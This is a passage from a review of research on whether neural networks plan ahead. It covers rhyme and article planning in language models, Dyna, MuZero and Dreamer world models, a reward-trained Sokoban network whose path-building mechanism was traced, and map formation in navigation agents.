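Under one definition, a language model plans ahead if it has an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular word or idea later on and also causes it to write earlier words that prepare for that word or idea. In "the capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This meets only the first condition, since the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

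Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In one task, the models continued "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer is "an accountant", so the choice of article has to take the coming noun into account. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" more than 80 per cent of the time when it was needed, and the models in between improved steadily with size.

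In the models, features for "accountant" activated other features that favour "an". When the researchers set the planning features to zero, the models did worse on nouns that need "an". Multiplying the features by five where a model had failed improved its performance a lot, while boosting random features did not help. Neither change had much effect on nouns that take "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and a model needs to look ahead only when the default is wrong.

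A sceptic could say that "an accountant" is a single unit to the model, as "New York" might be, so choosing "an" is only the start of producing that unit. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also look ahead to write "there *is* 1 dog", which is much less plausible as a single unit. In that task, some smaller models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result when choosing the verb, so they wrote "there *are* 1 dog".

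This is planning one or two words ahead. It is more like the announcer adjusting the sound of his "s" than a chess player comparing moves.

Rhyming couplets require more planning, but the Qwen-3 models did little when writing them. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 opening lines to complete as couplets, and the largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. The rhyme usually had little influence on how it began the second line. Near the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line caused it to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. When the researchers replaced one rhyme sound with another, the larger models ended about 40 per cent of lines with the new rhyme, which met the first condition. But the new words in the middle of the line made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the old ones had.

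The largest model had a few features that prepared for short phrases, such as "in the night". Inserting these features into ordinary stories sometimes made a model write the whole phrase. The features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

### Readable but unused

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined where in the text a model represents a coming rhyme. They trained simple linear functions, called probes, to predict the rhyme word from a model's internal state at various positions, using Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, the rhyme was much easier to predict at the line break than just after it. In ordinary text, a probe predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than a baseline using only word frequency.

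So far, all three families appear to plan at the line break. Ma and Rui then overwrote the models' internal state. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and replaced its state at one position with the state from the same line ending in "fear". If the model was using the rhyme stored there, its next line should rhyme with "fear". In one successful case, it wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

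The table gives the share of second lines that took the substituted rhyme when Ma and Rui overwrote all layers at the position.

| Model | Rhyme word overwritten | Line break overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. About halfway through its 62 layers, the line break replaced the rhyme word as the position that controlled the rhyme. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads, the parts of a network that copy information between positions. The other models kept using the rhyme word itself while they generated the second line.

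A probe can detect information that a model does not use, so it could read the rhyme at the line break even in models that did not use it there. One explanation for the rhyme being present is that the line break routinely takes in information from the words just before it, including the rhyme.

The experiment used only five pairs of opening lines, and it measured the final rhyme without checking whether the earlier words prepared for it. Ma and Rui also acknowledge that an inserted state might influence the model in a way its own state normally does not.

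### Twenty-three models

Maar and colleagues reached a more sweeping conclusion: implicit planning is universal in language models, from one billion parameters up. They tested 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters. For two rhyme sounds, say "-ick" and "-ain", they averaged a model's internal state over 85 lines ending in each sound and computed a steering vector:

s = 1.5 × (average for "-ain" − average for "-ick")

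Adding this vector at the end of a line that rhymes with "brick" should make the model rhyme with "rain" instead. This worked about as often as the models rhymed at all, except in a couple of the weakest models.

To test whether the model prepares for a rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that last word again. Even without the first line to indicate the rhyme, the model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have made that rhyme more likely. Lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as well. In one example, a house of "reddish brick" stood for years "enduring every trick", but under steering it endured "sun and rain".

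This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who found little preparation in couplets. Part of the difference comes from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model towards the new rhyme when they checked whether the new words helped it reach that rhyme, and strong steering could hide a modest contribution from the words. Maar and colleagues removed the rhyme, which shows more clearly what the words contribute. But their test cannot distinguish a line planned from the start from one that turns towards its rhyme in the last few words, as "sun and" does. Both sets of results would fit a model that often plans a few words ahead but rarely plans much further.

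Whether "universal" is the right word also depends on where one intervenes. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but changing a model's state there is close to changing the word it has just read, so it is not surprising that the rhyme changes. Steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. This agrees with Ma and Rui, who did not test Gemma-2-9B. In both Gemma models, steering at the line break also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so among the open models, the evidence for planning a rhyme as Claude 3.5 Haiku does is strongest for these two.

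Size alone does not explain which models do this, since a model with 9 billion parameters does and one with 70 billion apparently does not. All of these models are smaller or older than the leading systems of late 2026, so the weak planning in Qwen-3 is little evidence of what those systems can do.

Maar and colleagues tested most models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The earlier versions, trained to predict text, already showed signs of planning, so a model can learn to prepare for later words without being rewarded for it. The later versions scored higher. Reward may have contributed, but instruction training usually also includes worked examples to imitate, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

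Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why reward might encourage planning. During prediction training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" from the text before it has to predict "accountant", so the mistake has little effect on its later predictions. A model that learns by reward from its own writing has to continue from the wrong article. Nobody has yet tested this explanation on the couplets. If it is correct, reward can encourage planning even in a learner that gained most of its knowledge through prediction.

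## Game programs built to plan with a learned model

Researchers have to rely on indirect signs to tell whether a rat or a language model plans. But engineers can build a world model and a planning method into a game program, then remove one part at a time and measure how much worse the program plays. They also choose what each part learns from, so they can test how good a world model becomes when it learns from reward alone.

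### Learning from imagined steps

*Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) set out the Dyna scheme for updating values with both real and imagined experience. After each real action, a Dyna program records the resulting situation and reward in its model and corrects its values by the temporal-difference rule. It also picks situations and actions to imagine, gets their outcomes from the model, and applies the same rule.

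*Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton's summary of this work, compared programs that took 0, 10 or 100 imagined steps for each real step in a maze. The maze had six rows of nine squares, and only reaching the goal earned a reward. Without imagined steps, the program had learned only the last move before the goal by the middle of its second run. With 100, it had by then worked out good moves for a large part of the maze, and it usually took the shortest path by its fourth run.

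Sutton also changed the maze after the programs had learned it. When he blocked the short path and opened a longer one, two versions of Dyna found the new route after about 800 steps, while the original version got almost no further reward. When he opened a shortcut and left the old path alone, the only version to find it was one that added a bonus to actions it had not tried for a long time. The other programs' models still had a wall where the shortcut was, and their usual route never took them there to correct the mistake. In a maze that never changes, however, the bonus makes a program waste steps rechecking old walls.

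*Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* points out that no planning comes between perception and action in a Dyna program. The program plans beforehand and stores the results, so it can react as quickly as a model-free learner.

### One move in MuZero

MuZero, from the AI company DeepMind, plans when it has to choose a move. Its predecessor AlphaZero planned with the actual rules of Go, chess or shogi (Japanese chess), which its designers had programmed in. MuZero is given only the legal moves in the current position and has to learn the rest. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it does this with three connected neural networks.

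MuZero's first function turns the last eight Go positions into an internal state, a large array of numbers. The second takes an internal state and a possible move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. The third takes an internal state and predicts its value and the probability that each move is the right one. MuZero can apply the second function repeatedly to follow a line of play without making the moves on the board.

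It does this 800 times before each move in a board game. Each of these simulations starts from the current position and follows moves it has already explored until it reaches a new one. MuZero evaluates the state after that move and uses the result to update the average value of every move on the way there. At each point along the path, it takes the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √ΣN / (1 + N(a))

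Q(a) is the average value found so far for move *a*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(a) is the probability the network assigned to the move before any search, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and ΣN is the total for all moves. The factor *c* is 1.25 + log((ΣN + 19,653) / 19,652), which stays close to 1.25 in a search of this size.

Suppose there are three moves and the search has made 25 tries, so that √ΣN is 5.

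| Move | Q | P | N | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 16 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 7 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.82 |

Move C looks worst so far, but the search has hardly tried it, so it simulates C next. If that simulation returns 0.10, C's average falls to 0.30 and its score to 0.62, and the search goes back to A.

MuZero then picks its move according to how often the search tried each one. If 600 of 800 simulations tried move A, 150 tried B and 50 tried C, it plays A with a probability of 75 per cent early in training, and more often later on. The network is also trained to predict these proportions. If it had given A a probability of 50 per cent before the search, training moves this towards 75 per cent, so that the next search starts from a better guess.

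### A model shaped by reward

During training, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has played, runs its model through the next five moves, and compares the predictions with what happened. The predicted rewards should match the real ones, the predicted values should match the final result (or, in video games, the points that followed), and the predicted moves should match those the search recommended. The search recommends moves by their value, so all three targets depend on reward. The training doesn't require the internal state to contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

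MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, using a model it had learned from reward and practice. This result is good evidence for defenders of reward-based learning, but reward did not produce the planning, because the designers wrote the search and decided how the program would use the model.

A model of this kind should do badly at latent learning. In a maze without food, the correct prediction of reward and value is zero everywhere, and a network can make that prediction without distinguishing one corridor from another. These predictions give the search no basis for choosing between moves, so its recommendations carry no information about the layout either. Blodgett's rats learned something under these conditions, but MuZero could match them only by storing records of its exploration and training on them again once the food appeared.

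MuZero also beat the best model-free programs at Atari 2600 video games. It outscored R2D2, the previous leader, in 42 of 57 games after about half as much play. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained another version to learn more from the same data by rerunning its search on past play. After 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play, its median score was 731 per cent, on a scale where 100 per cent matches human testers. Three model-free programs with the same amount of play reached 192, 231 and 431 per cent.

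Those programs differed from MuZero in many ways, so Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a more informative comparison. They kept MuZero's network size and amount of training but replaced its learning method with Q-learning, a model-free method that learns a value for each action. In Ms. Pacman, this version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

### What the search contributes

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues separated three uses of MuZero's search: choosing actions during training, computing the targets the network learns from, and choosing actions in the final test. They trained versions with different combinations of these uses on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. In the table, 0 per cent is the score of an untrained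 network and 100 per cent is the score of the full program.

| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one step of lookahead for the targets) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions in training | 66.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search therefore came during training. In most of these tasks, a trained MuZero that acts on its network's first guess does nearly as well as one that searches before every action, though search during the final test helped considerably in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. Search has trained a policy that mostly works without it. Something similar may have happened in rats that press a lever out of habit after long practice. In both cases, the stored policy is good enough as long as nothing changes.

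Searching only two steps ahead during training also gave reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments may not demand much reasoning, so these results may understate what planning can do in harder ones.

MuZero did poorly when its surroundings changed, which is when planning should be most useful. Hamrick and colleagues trained it on up to 100 mazes of a simplified Pacman game and tested it on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly, and very long searches made it play worse. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator helped more, but the scores stayed well below those of a program trained on the new mazes. The search still relied on what the network had learned in the old mazes to estimate the value of positions and make first guesses about good moves.

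### How errors mislead a search

Errors in a learned model grow as it predicts further ahead, because each prediction starts from the previous one. If a model gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and one mistake makes every later step wrong, a five-step prediction is fully correct about 90 per cent of the time, but a 50-step prediction only about 36 per cent. *World Models*, a 2026 survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues, lists these compounding errors among the field's persistent problems.

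Searching adds a second problem, because a program that picks the move with the highest estimate tends to pick one that the model overrates. Suppose ten moves are all worth 0.5, and the model's estimates are off by independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.65 on average. With 100 moves it will be about 0.75, so a wider search tends to pick a move that is overrated by more.

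*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured these errors in two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and in the Atari game Breakout. The model predicted rewards almost perfectly one or two steps ahead and less well further on. Its errors were also larger for sequences of actions that MuZero rarely took. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training gave very inaccurate estimates of how well MuZero's later, better policies would perform, which makes it hard to find such policies by searching with those models.

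He and colleagues then gave every action the same initial probability in the search and replaced the network's value estimates with random play inside the model. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, but worked much better when it used the true simulator instead of the learned model. So besides saving time, the term P(a) in the selection formula keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is most accurate.

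This seems to conflict with Schrittwieser and colleagues' result in Go, where the learned model did as well as a perfect one even when MuZero searched for 100 times as long as in training. But in that test, MuZero's first guesses and value estimates guided the search. Both results fit a model that is reliable near the program's usual play and unreliable elsewhere. The learned model's main benefit, He and colleagues suspect, may be to help the network represent values and policies, much as extra computation can help programs that learn to plan without a built-in search.

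A better model solves only part of the problem. When Hamrick and colleagues made MuZero try all actions evenly, its performance collapsed even with a perfect simulator, probably because its value estimates were also wrong for actions it seldom took.

### Training inside an imagined world

The Dreamer programs learn their model from a different signal, by reconstructing the images they receive. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model compresses each image into a short code and learns to reconstruct the image from that code. It also predicts rewards, and it predicts the next code from the current one and the action. A critic network estimates values, and an actor network chooses actions. Both train on imagined 16-step sequences that start from remembered situations.

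Like its predecessor Dyna, DreamerV3 uses its world model only for training. The model is detailed, but during play the actor picks each action without using it to look ahead.

An image contains far more information than a reward, and this matters most when rewards are rare. In the video game Minecraft, experienced players need about 20 minutes of gathering materials and making tools to find a diamond. DreamerV3 was the first program to find one from scratch, without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier version of the DreamerV3 paper, reports that every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps, while none of the rival programs found any. When the researchers stopped either the images or the rewards from shaping the model's internal codes, DreamerV3 turned out to depend mostly on the images. The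 actor and critic still needed reward for training, but most of the program's knowledge of the world came from prediction.

Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from recordings, without playing the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside its own model. In 1,000 hour-long test games, it made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. A program that started from a large vision-language model and learned by imitation from the same recordings made the pickaxe in 11 per cent.

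Most of the recordings did not need to include the players' key presses and mouse movements. When only 100 hours included them, the model predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as when all the recordings did, at least by standard measures of image quality. It also predicted the effects of actions fairly well in two regions of the game that it had seen only in video without recorded actions.

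Hafner and colleagues tested the model by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. But the model's memory covered only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed into other items.

Half of the clips showed players succeeding at a task. Hafner and colleagues did not train the model's predictions on these clips, because doing so might have made it predict success too often. They also hid the current task from the part that predicts the future, so that only actions could influence its predictions. Some proposals for safer AI also separate a system's goals from its model, but for other reasons.

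### New goals for an old model

A model that predicts images should be useful for a new goal, since the layout of a maze, for example, stays the same when the food moves. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues tested this in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), using programs based on DreamerV3. Each program explored without a task, driven by one of 24 artificial motives, such as seeking events that its model predicted badly or situations it had rarely visited. The researchers then trained a new policy inside the finished model to perform a task.

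After a million steps of exploration, many of these programs controlled simulated bodies as well as programs that had trained on the task's reward from the start. In Craftax, a simplified game in the style of Minecraft, the best reached 51 per cent of the score of a program trained on the task. This is latent learning in a machine, though only partly without reward, because the artificial motives are themselves rewards for exploring. Those rewards decided only where the program went, and its model learned there from errors in its predictions.

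A model-free program that explored in the same way could not practise the new task in imagination, so it would need more real experience or stored records that include the new reward. In Craftax, more imagined practice improved the model-based program's first attempts at a task but could slow its improvement once it began playing the real game.

An accurate model also does not show how far away a goal is. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove this for models that represent situations as points in an abstract space. Suppose one goal lies 3 units away along the first axis and another lies 4 units away along the second. Doubling every distance along the first axis puts the first goal 6 units away, which makes the second goal the closer one, but the model can still make the same predictions.

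Sommer and Schilling tested planners in a world of two rooms joined by a door, where a goal just behind the wall can be a long walk away. A standard planner tried 9,000 imagined action sequences per decision. When it judged them by distance in the model's space, it reached distant goals in 13 per cent of cases. When it used an estimate of the remaining steps, learned by a temporal-difference rule, it succeeded in 73 per cent. A planner that had also learned to improve its plans succeeded in 99 per cent with only nine imagined sequences.

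### High scores with poor models

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) asked whether programs that do well have accurate models. They studied DreamerV3 and two other programs on three simple tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. They gave each model a starting situation and a series of actions, then compared its predictions with the internal states the program formed when it saw the real results.

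DreamerV3 and a program called TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. On the cart task, TD-MPC2's predictions ten steps ahead scored 97 per cent for matching the later states when it received exact positions and speeds, but only 30 per cent when it received only images. Part of the difficulty was judging speed from the images. When the researchers also supplied the correct speeds, the score rose to 81 per cent, but the reward hardly changed.

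The researchers then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that predict rewards, values and actions, and planned with its model alone. The program did as well as before where the model was accurate, but its performance dropped sharply where the model was poor, as in the cart task with images. The removed parts had therefore been compensating for the poor model. The third program, LeWM, learns its model without reward and has no such parts. It failed the cart task when working from images.

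Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe these results as counterexamples from simple settings, which need not apply to every world model. They are still a problem for the claim that outward behaviour is enough to judge a program by, because programs that earn nearly the same reward can differ internally as much as the three learners in the corridor example.

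## A Sokoban program trained by reward that learned to plan

MuZero's designers gave it a model to train and a search procedure that uses the model. A harder test of reward-only learning is to train a network without either on a task that seems to require planning, then examine its internal workings. Several research groups have done this with a program that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so many mistakes are permanent. A box against a wall can only slide along it, and a box in a corner can never move again. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target may also block the way for the others.

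### A network with no planner

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. It earned 10 points for completing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. The training algorithm changes the policy in the direction

(g − v) ∇ log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability the network gave to the action it took, *g* is the reward that followed, and *v* is the reward it had predicted. If it predicted 6 and got 9, the action becomes more likely. If it got 3, the action becomes less likely. This is close to Thorndike's law of effect. Nothing in the training asks the network to predict the next position of the boxes, and no part of the program searches.

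The design suits the game in two ways. The network's memory is a set of grids with the same layout as the board, and the network updates them with kernels, small tables of weights that it applies the same way around every square. It also runs its three layers three times before each move, so it can compute in stages.

The table shows how many new levels this network and some others solved after a billion steps of training.

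| Network | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Grid-shaped memory | 99% |
| Deep network without memory | 96% |
| Network that imagines future steps with a built-in model | 84% |
| Memory without the grid layout | 74% |
| Network structured like a search tree | 57% |
| Network structured like a standard planning algorithm | 56% |

The networks whose structure imitated planning did worse than two general-purpose networks. The performance of the network with grid-shaped memory fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven boxes. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for the first few steps, it solved about 5 per cent more of the harder levels. The board did not change during the wait, so a network that only looked up stored responses should not have improved.

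Guez and colleagues called this a "behaviourist approach" because they judged planning by what the program did, not how it worked. Their results left open whether the network planned or had learned very good rules of thumb.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained linear probes on the network's memory. For each square, a probe used the 32 numbers that one layer stores there to predict which way a box would next leave the square, if at all. Other probes predicted the player's movements. Both kinds of probe did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed something about its future moves.

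Over the whole board, the predicted directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. These are selected examples, but a measurement over 1,000 games supports them. When the network had to stand still for five steps, the paths matched its later moves better and better.

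The researchers then changed the network's plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could be pushed along either a short or a long route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In the layer where this worked best, the network solved the level by the long route in 98.8 per cent of attempts for the player and 80.6 per cent for the box, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 per cent when they added random patterns of similar size. Damage alone would be unlikely to make the network complete the level by the chosen detour.

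Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network saved during training. The network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once its memory represented future moves well, which suggests that the plans explain the behaviour Guez and colleagues had noticed.

### Walking in circles

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI trained their own copy of the network. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), they could predict over 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead. When they changed a planned push on ordinary difficult levels, the change had the intended effect only 49 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 82 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box. Because they changed the plan at only one square, the network often returned to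 a good plan.

Early in a level, the network also often walked in a circle without touching a box. In this version it lost 0.1 points per step and gained 10 for finishing a level, so circling for six steps raised its expected score if it increased the chance of finishing by more than about six percentage points.

Taufeeque and colleagues examined 13,702 of these circles and found good evidence that the network was gaining time to compute:

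- At the start of a circle, its plan was worse than at the same point in other games. The probe's accuracy score was 51 per cent, compared with 68.
- During a circle, the plan grew by about 2.0 squares per step, compared with 1.4 at other times.
- Making the network stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early circles.
- When the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still at a lower cost, it replaced many of its circles with standing still.

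Reward explains why the circling persisted through training but doesn't by itself show what the circling is for. The researchers learned that by following the plan inside the network.

The researchers were less sure whether the network searches, meaning that it generates several plans, compares their values and chooses the best. They did not find a value stored for each plan, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search in this way. Their next study found something closer to a search.

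### How the network builds a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the computation through the network's weights. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In a "box-right" channel, a high number on a square means that the player will push a box there to the right. Similar channels cover the other directions and the player's own movements. The researchers call 59 of these channels "path channels", and one can read the plan from them without training a probe.

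The network builds a path in several stages:

1. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets start short pieces of path beside them.
2. Extension kernels lengthen each piece by one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Weaker kernels add turns, so a path normally goes straight on while it can.
3. Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the channels, which stop a path from continuing through them.
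4. Where two directions compete on a square, each weakens the other until the stronger one remains.

Suppose a box stands on square A, with B, C and D in a row to its right and a wall beyond D. Squares E and F lie below D, and the target is below F. The player has room to stand to the left of A and above D. In simplified form, the plan grows like this:

| Stage | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
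| Start | right | – | – | – | – | down |
| First extension | right | right | – | – | down | down |
| Second extension | right | right | right | down | down | down |

The path starts as two pieces, "right" at the box and "down" at F, because a box pushed down from F lands on the target. The forward kernel writes "right" on B, because a box pushed right from A lands on B. The backward kernel writes "down" on E, because a box pushed down from E lands on F. After the second extension the two pieces meet, because a box pushed right from C lands on D, where the path down begins. The forward kernel would next write "right" on D, but the wall beyond D cancels it. The turning kernel instead passes activity from "right" on C to "down" on D, which strengthens the correct direction.

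If both directions were possible on a square, they would compete. Say "down" starts at 0.8 and "right" at 0.6, and each loses half of the other's value at every round. After one round they stand at 0.5 and 0.2, and after two at 0.4 and −0.05, so only "down" remains. (These numbers are invented, and the real kernels also strengthen each direction's own activity.)

To carry out the plan, the player has to get behind the box. The channels for the player's movements copy the box's path, shifted by one square, and add a route from the player to the box. Other channels select the direction stored on the player's square, which becomes the next move. When the network receives the new board, it erases the part of the path it has just completed.

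The same kernels let the network abandon a path that reaches a dead end. In one large level, the path growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, turned, and ran into a wall. The negative number at the wall spread back along the path and weakened it, until the other branch at the junction replaced it and led to the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the numbers at the wall positive, the network planned a path straight through it. They repeated this test in 512 levels. In channels for distant moves, the change prevented the weakening in 85 per cent of cases. It did so in only 49 per cent of cases in channels for the next few moves, where competition between directions also produces negative numbers.

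A broader test also supported the labels. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 58 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41 per cent, so the difference is not just due to there being more path channels.

### What reward produced

The extension kernels contain a piece of a world model. The kernel for "right" encodes the fact that a box pushed right ends up one square further right, and the negative numbers at walls encode where the box cannot go. The designers did not build in these facts, and the training did not reward the network for predicting them. "Model-free" therefore describes the training algorithm and does not rule out that the network learned a model and plans with it.

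Defenders of reward-based learning can point out that the network needed only reward, without lessons in prediction or examples to imitate. But it learned much more than a tendency to respond, which counts against another part of their account. A follower of Skinner could fairly call the stored path a kind of private behaviour, shaped by reward like any other. Even so, an observer has to know about the path to predict that changing a few numbers inside the network will send a box the long way round.

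Bush and colleagues show that the network plans new routes when walls appear or disappear during a level, the sort of change a successor learner can't handle. But its planning is also narrower than a rat's in one respect, because it has no input for what a target is worth. If boxes on targets became worthless, the network would keep planning to put them there until someone retrained it, whereas Adams and Dickinson's rats adjusted to a spoiled food without retraining.

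The network's internal standard for choosing paths differs slightly from the reward. The network loses points for each step, but its path channels do not record path length. It normally finds short routes because they are the first to connect. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave it two partly drawn paths, each two squares from completion, it chose the 13-square path over the 7-square one. They describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning.

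### How far the result extends

This evidence comes from one game, and the full mechanism is known for only one family of networks. The researchers found the same main parts in four more copies trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism was not peculiar to the first network. However, these copies share a memory shaped like the board and kernels that treat every square alike, which makes it easy to learn a rule such as "extend the path by one square". Guez and colleagues' network without the grid layout solved fewer levels and did not improve with extra time. Reward may produce planning this readily only in networks with a suitable design.

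Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network without memory and in a simplified Pacman game, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The explanation of the Sokoban network is incomplete too. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of its channels. They do not know what determines when it leaves one box to work on another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can lead it to a worse plan. On boards much larger than those in training, paths fade before they connect. In a simple zigzag corridor, the network failed once the board reached 16 squares on a side. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares on a side, which is good evidence that the researchers understood why it had failed.

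Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, later gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it formed plans, without showing them Bush and colleagues' results. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of 11 findings. They did best at reading future moves from the network and less well at changing its behaviour, and they missed that it plans from both ends. The language models behind the agents may have been trained on the original paper, but rival systems that used the same kinds of model recovered less than 20 per cent of the findings, so memory alone probably does not explain the result.

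### Maps in blind agents

Programs trained by reward to navigate houses have also formed maps. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained simulated robots that could sense only their own movement. The robots knew where the goal was relative to their starting point and earned reward for getting closer and for arriving. They reached the goal in 95 per cent of trials in houses they had never entered. Without memory they almost always failed, and their success rate rose as they could remember more steps, up to about 1,000.

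Wijmans and colleagues then tested whether the memory held a map. After one robot had found its way to a goal, they copied its memory into a second robot, which they sent on the same journey. The memory helped the second robot do much better both on that journey and on the way back, and the robot usually skipped the first one's detours. A list of the first robot's turns would not have helped it skip the detours or find its way back. The researchers could also reconstruct a floor plan of the open space from the memory.

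These maps kept mainly what mattered for the robot's current journey and left out excursions that had not helped it reach its goal. Blodgett's rats, by contrast, learned the maze before it held any food. The variety of the training also mattered. A robot that trained in only one house, with fixed coordinates, memorised the shortest paths there and failed every trial elsewhere. The same kind of reward can produce something like a habit or something like a map, depending on whether memorised routes are good enough.

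### Foraging and chess

Reward alone achieved less in a more open-ended world. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to survive in large simulated landscapes where food runs out, predators hunt, and the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The agents explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food. The researchers could use an agent's memory to estimate its position 50 to 100 steps into the past or future.

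Simmons-Edler and colleagues present this as planning-like behaviour that emerges without a world model. But they had also trained these agents to predict their own position. When the researchers removed that extra task, they could no longer estimate the agents' positions better than chance, and the agents did worse in large landscapes. Wijmans's robots received their position as an input, which may be why they could build maps from reward alone. Predicting where an agent will go is also weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban interventions, because an agent that acts from habit is predictable too.

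Another approach is to recover a world model from an agent's stored values, which may be possible because those values depend on where actions lead. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) presents a method for doing this with model-free agents and uses the recovered model to pursue new rewards without further training. The method requires an agent that stores a value for each action, which the Sokoban network does not, and nobody has yet tested it in very large environments.

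The network inside the chess program Leela learned to look ahead, though not from reward alone. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied it with the program's usual search switched off. In difficult puzzles that the network solved, a probe could predict with 92 per cent accuracy the move the network's side would make on its next turn after the current one. Corrupting the network's information about the square where that later move would end made the network much less likely to find the right first move. But this version of the network had learned by imitating the results of an earlier program's search, so its training examples already contained the products of planning.

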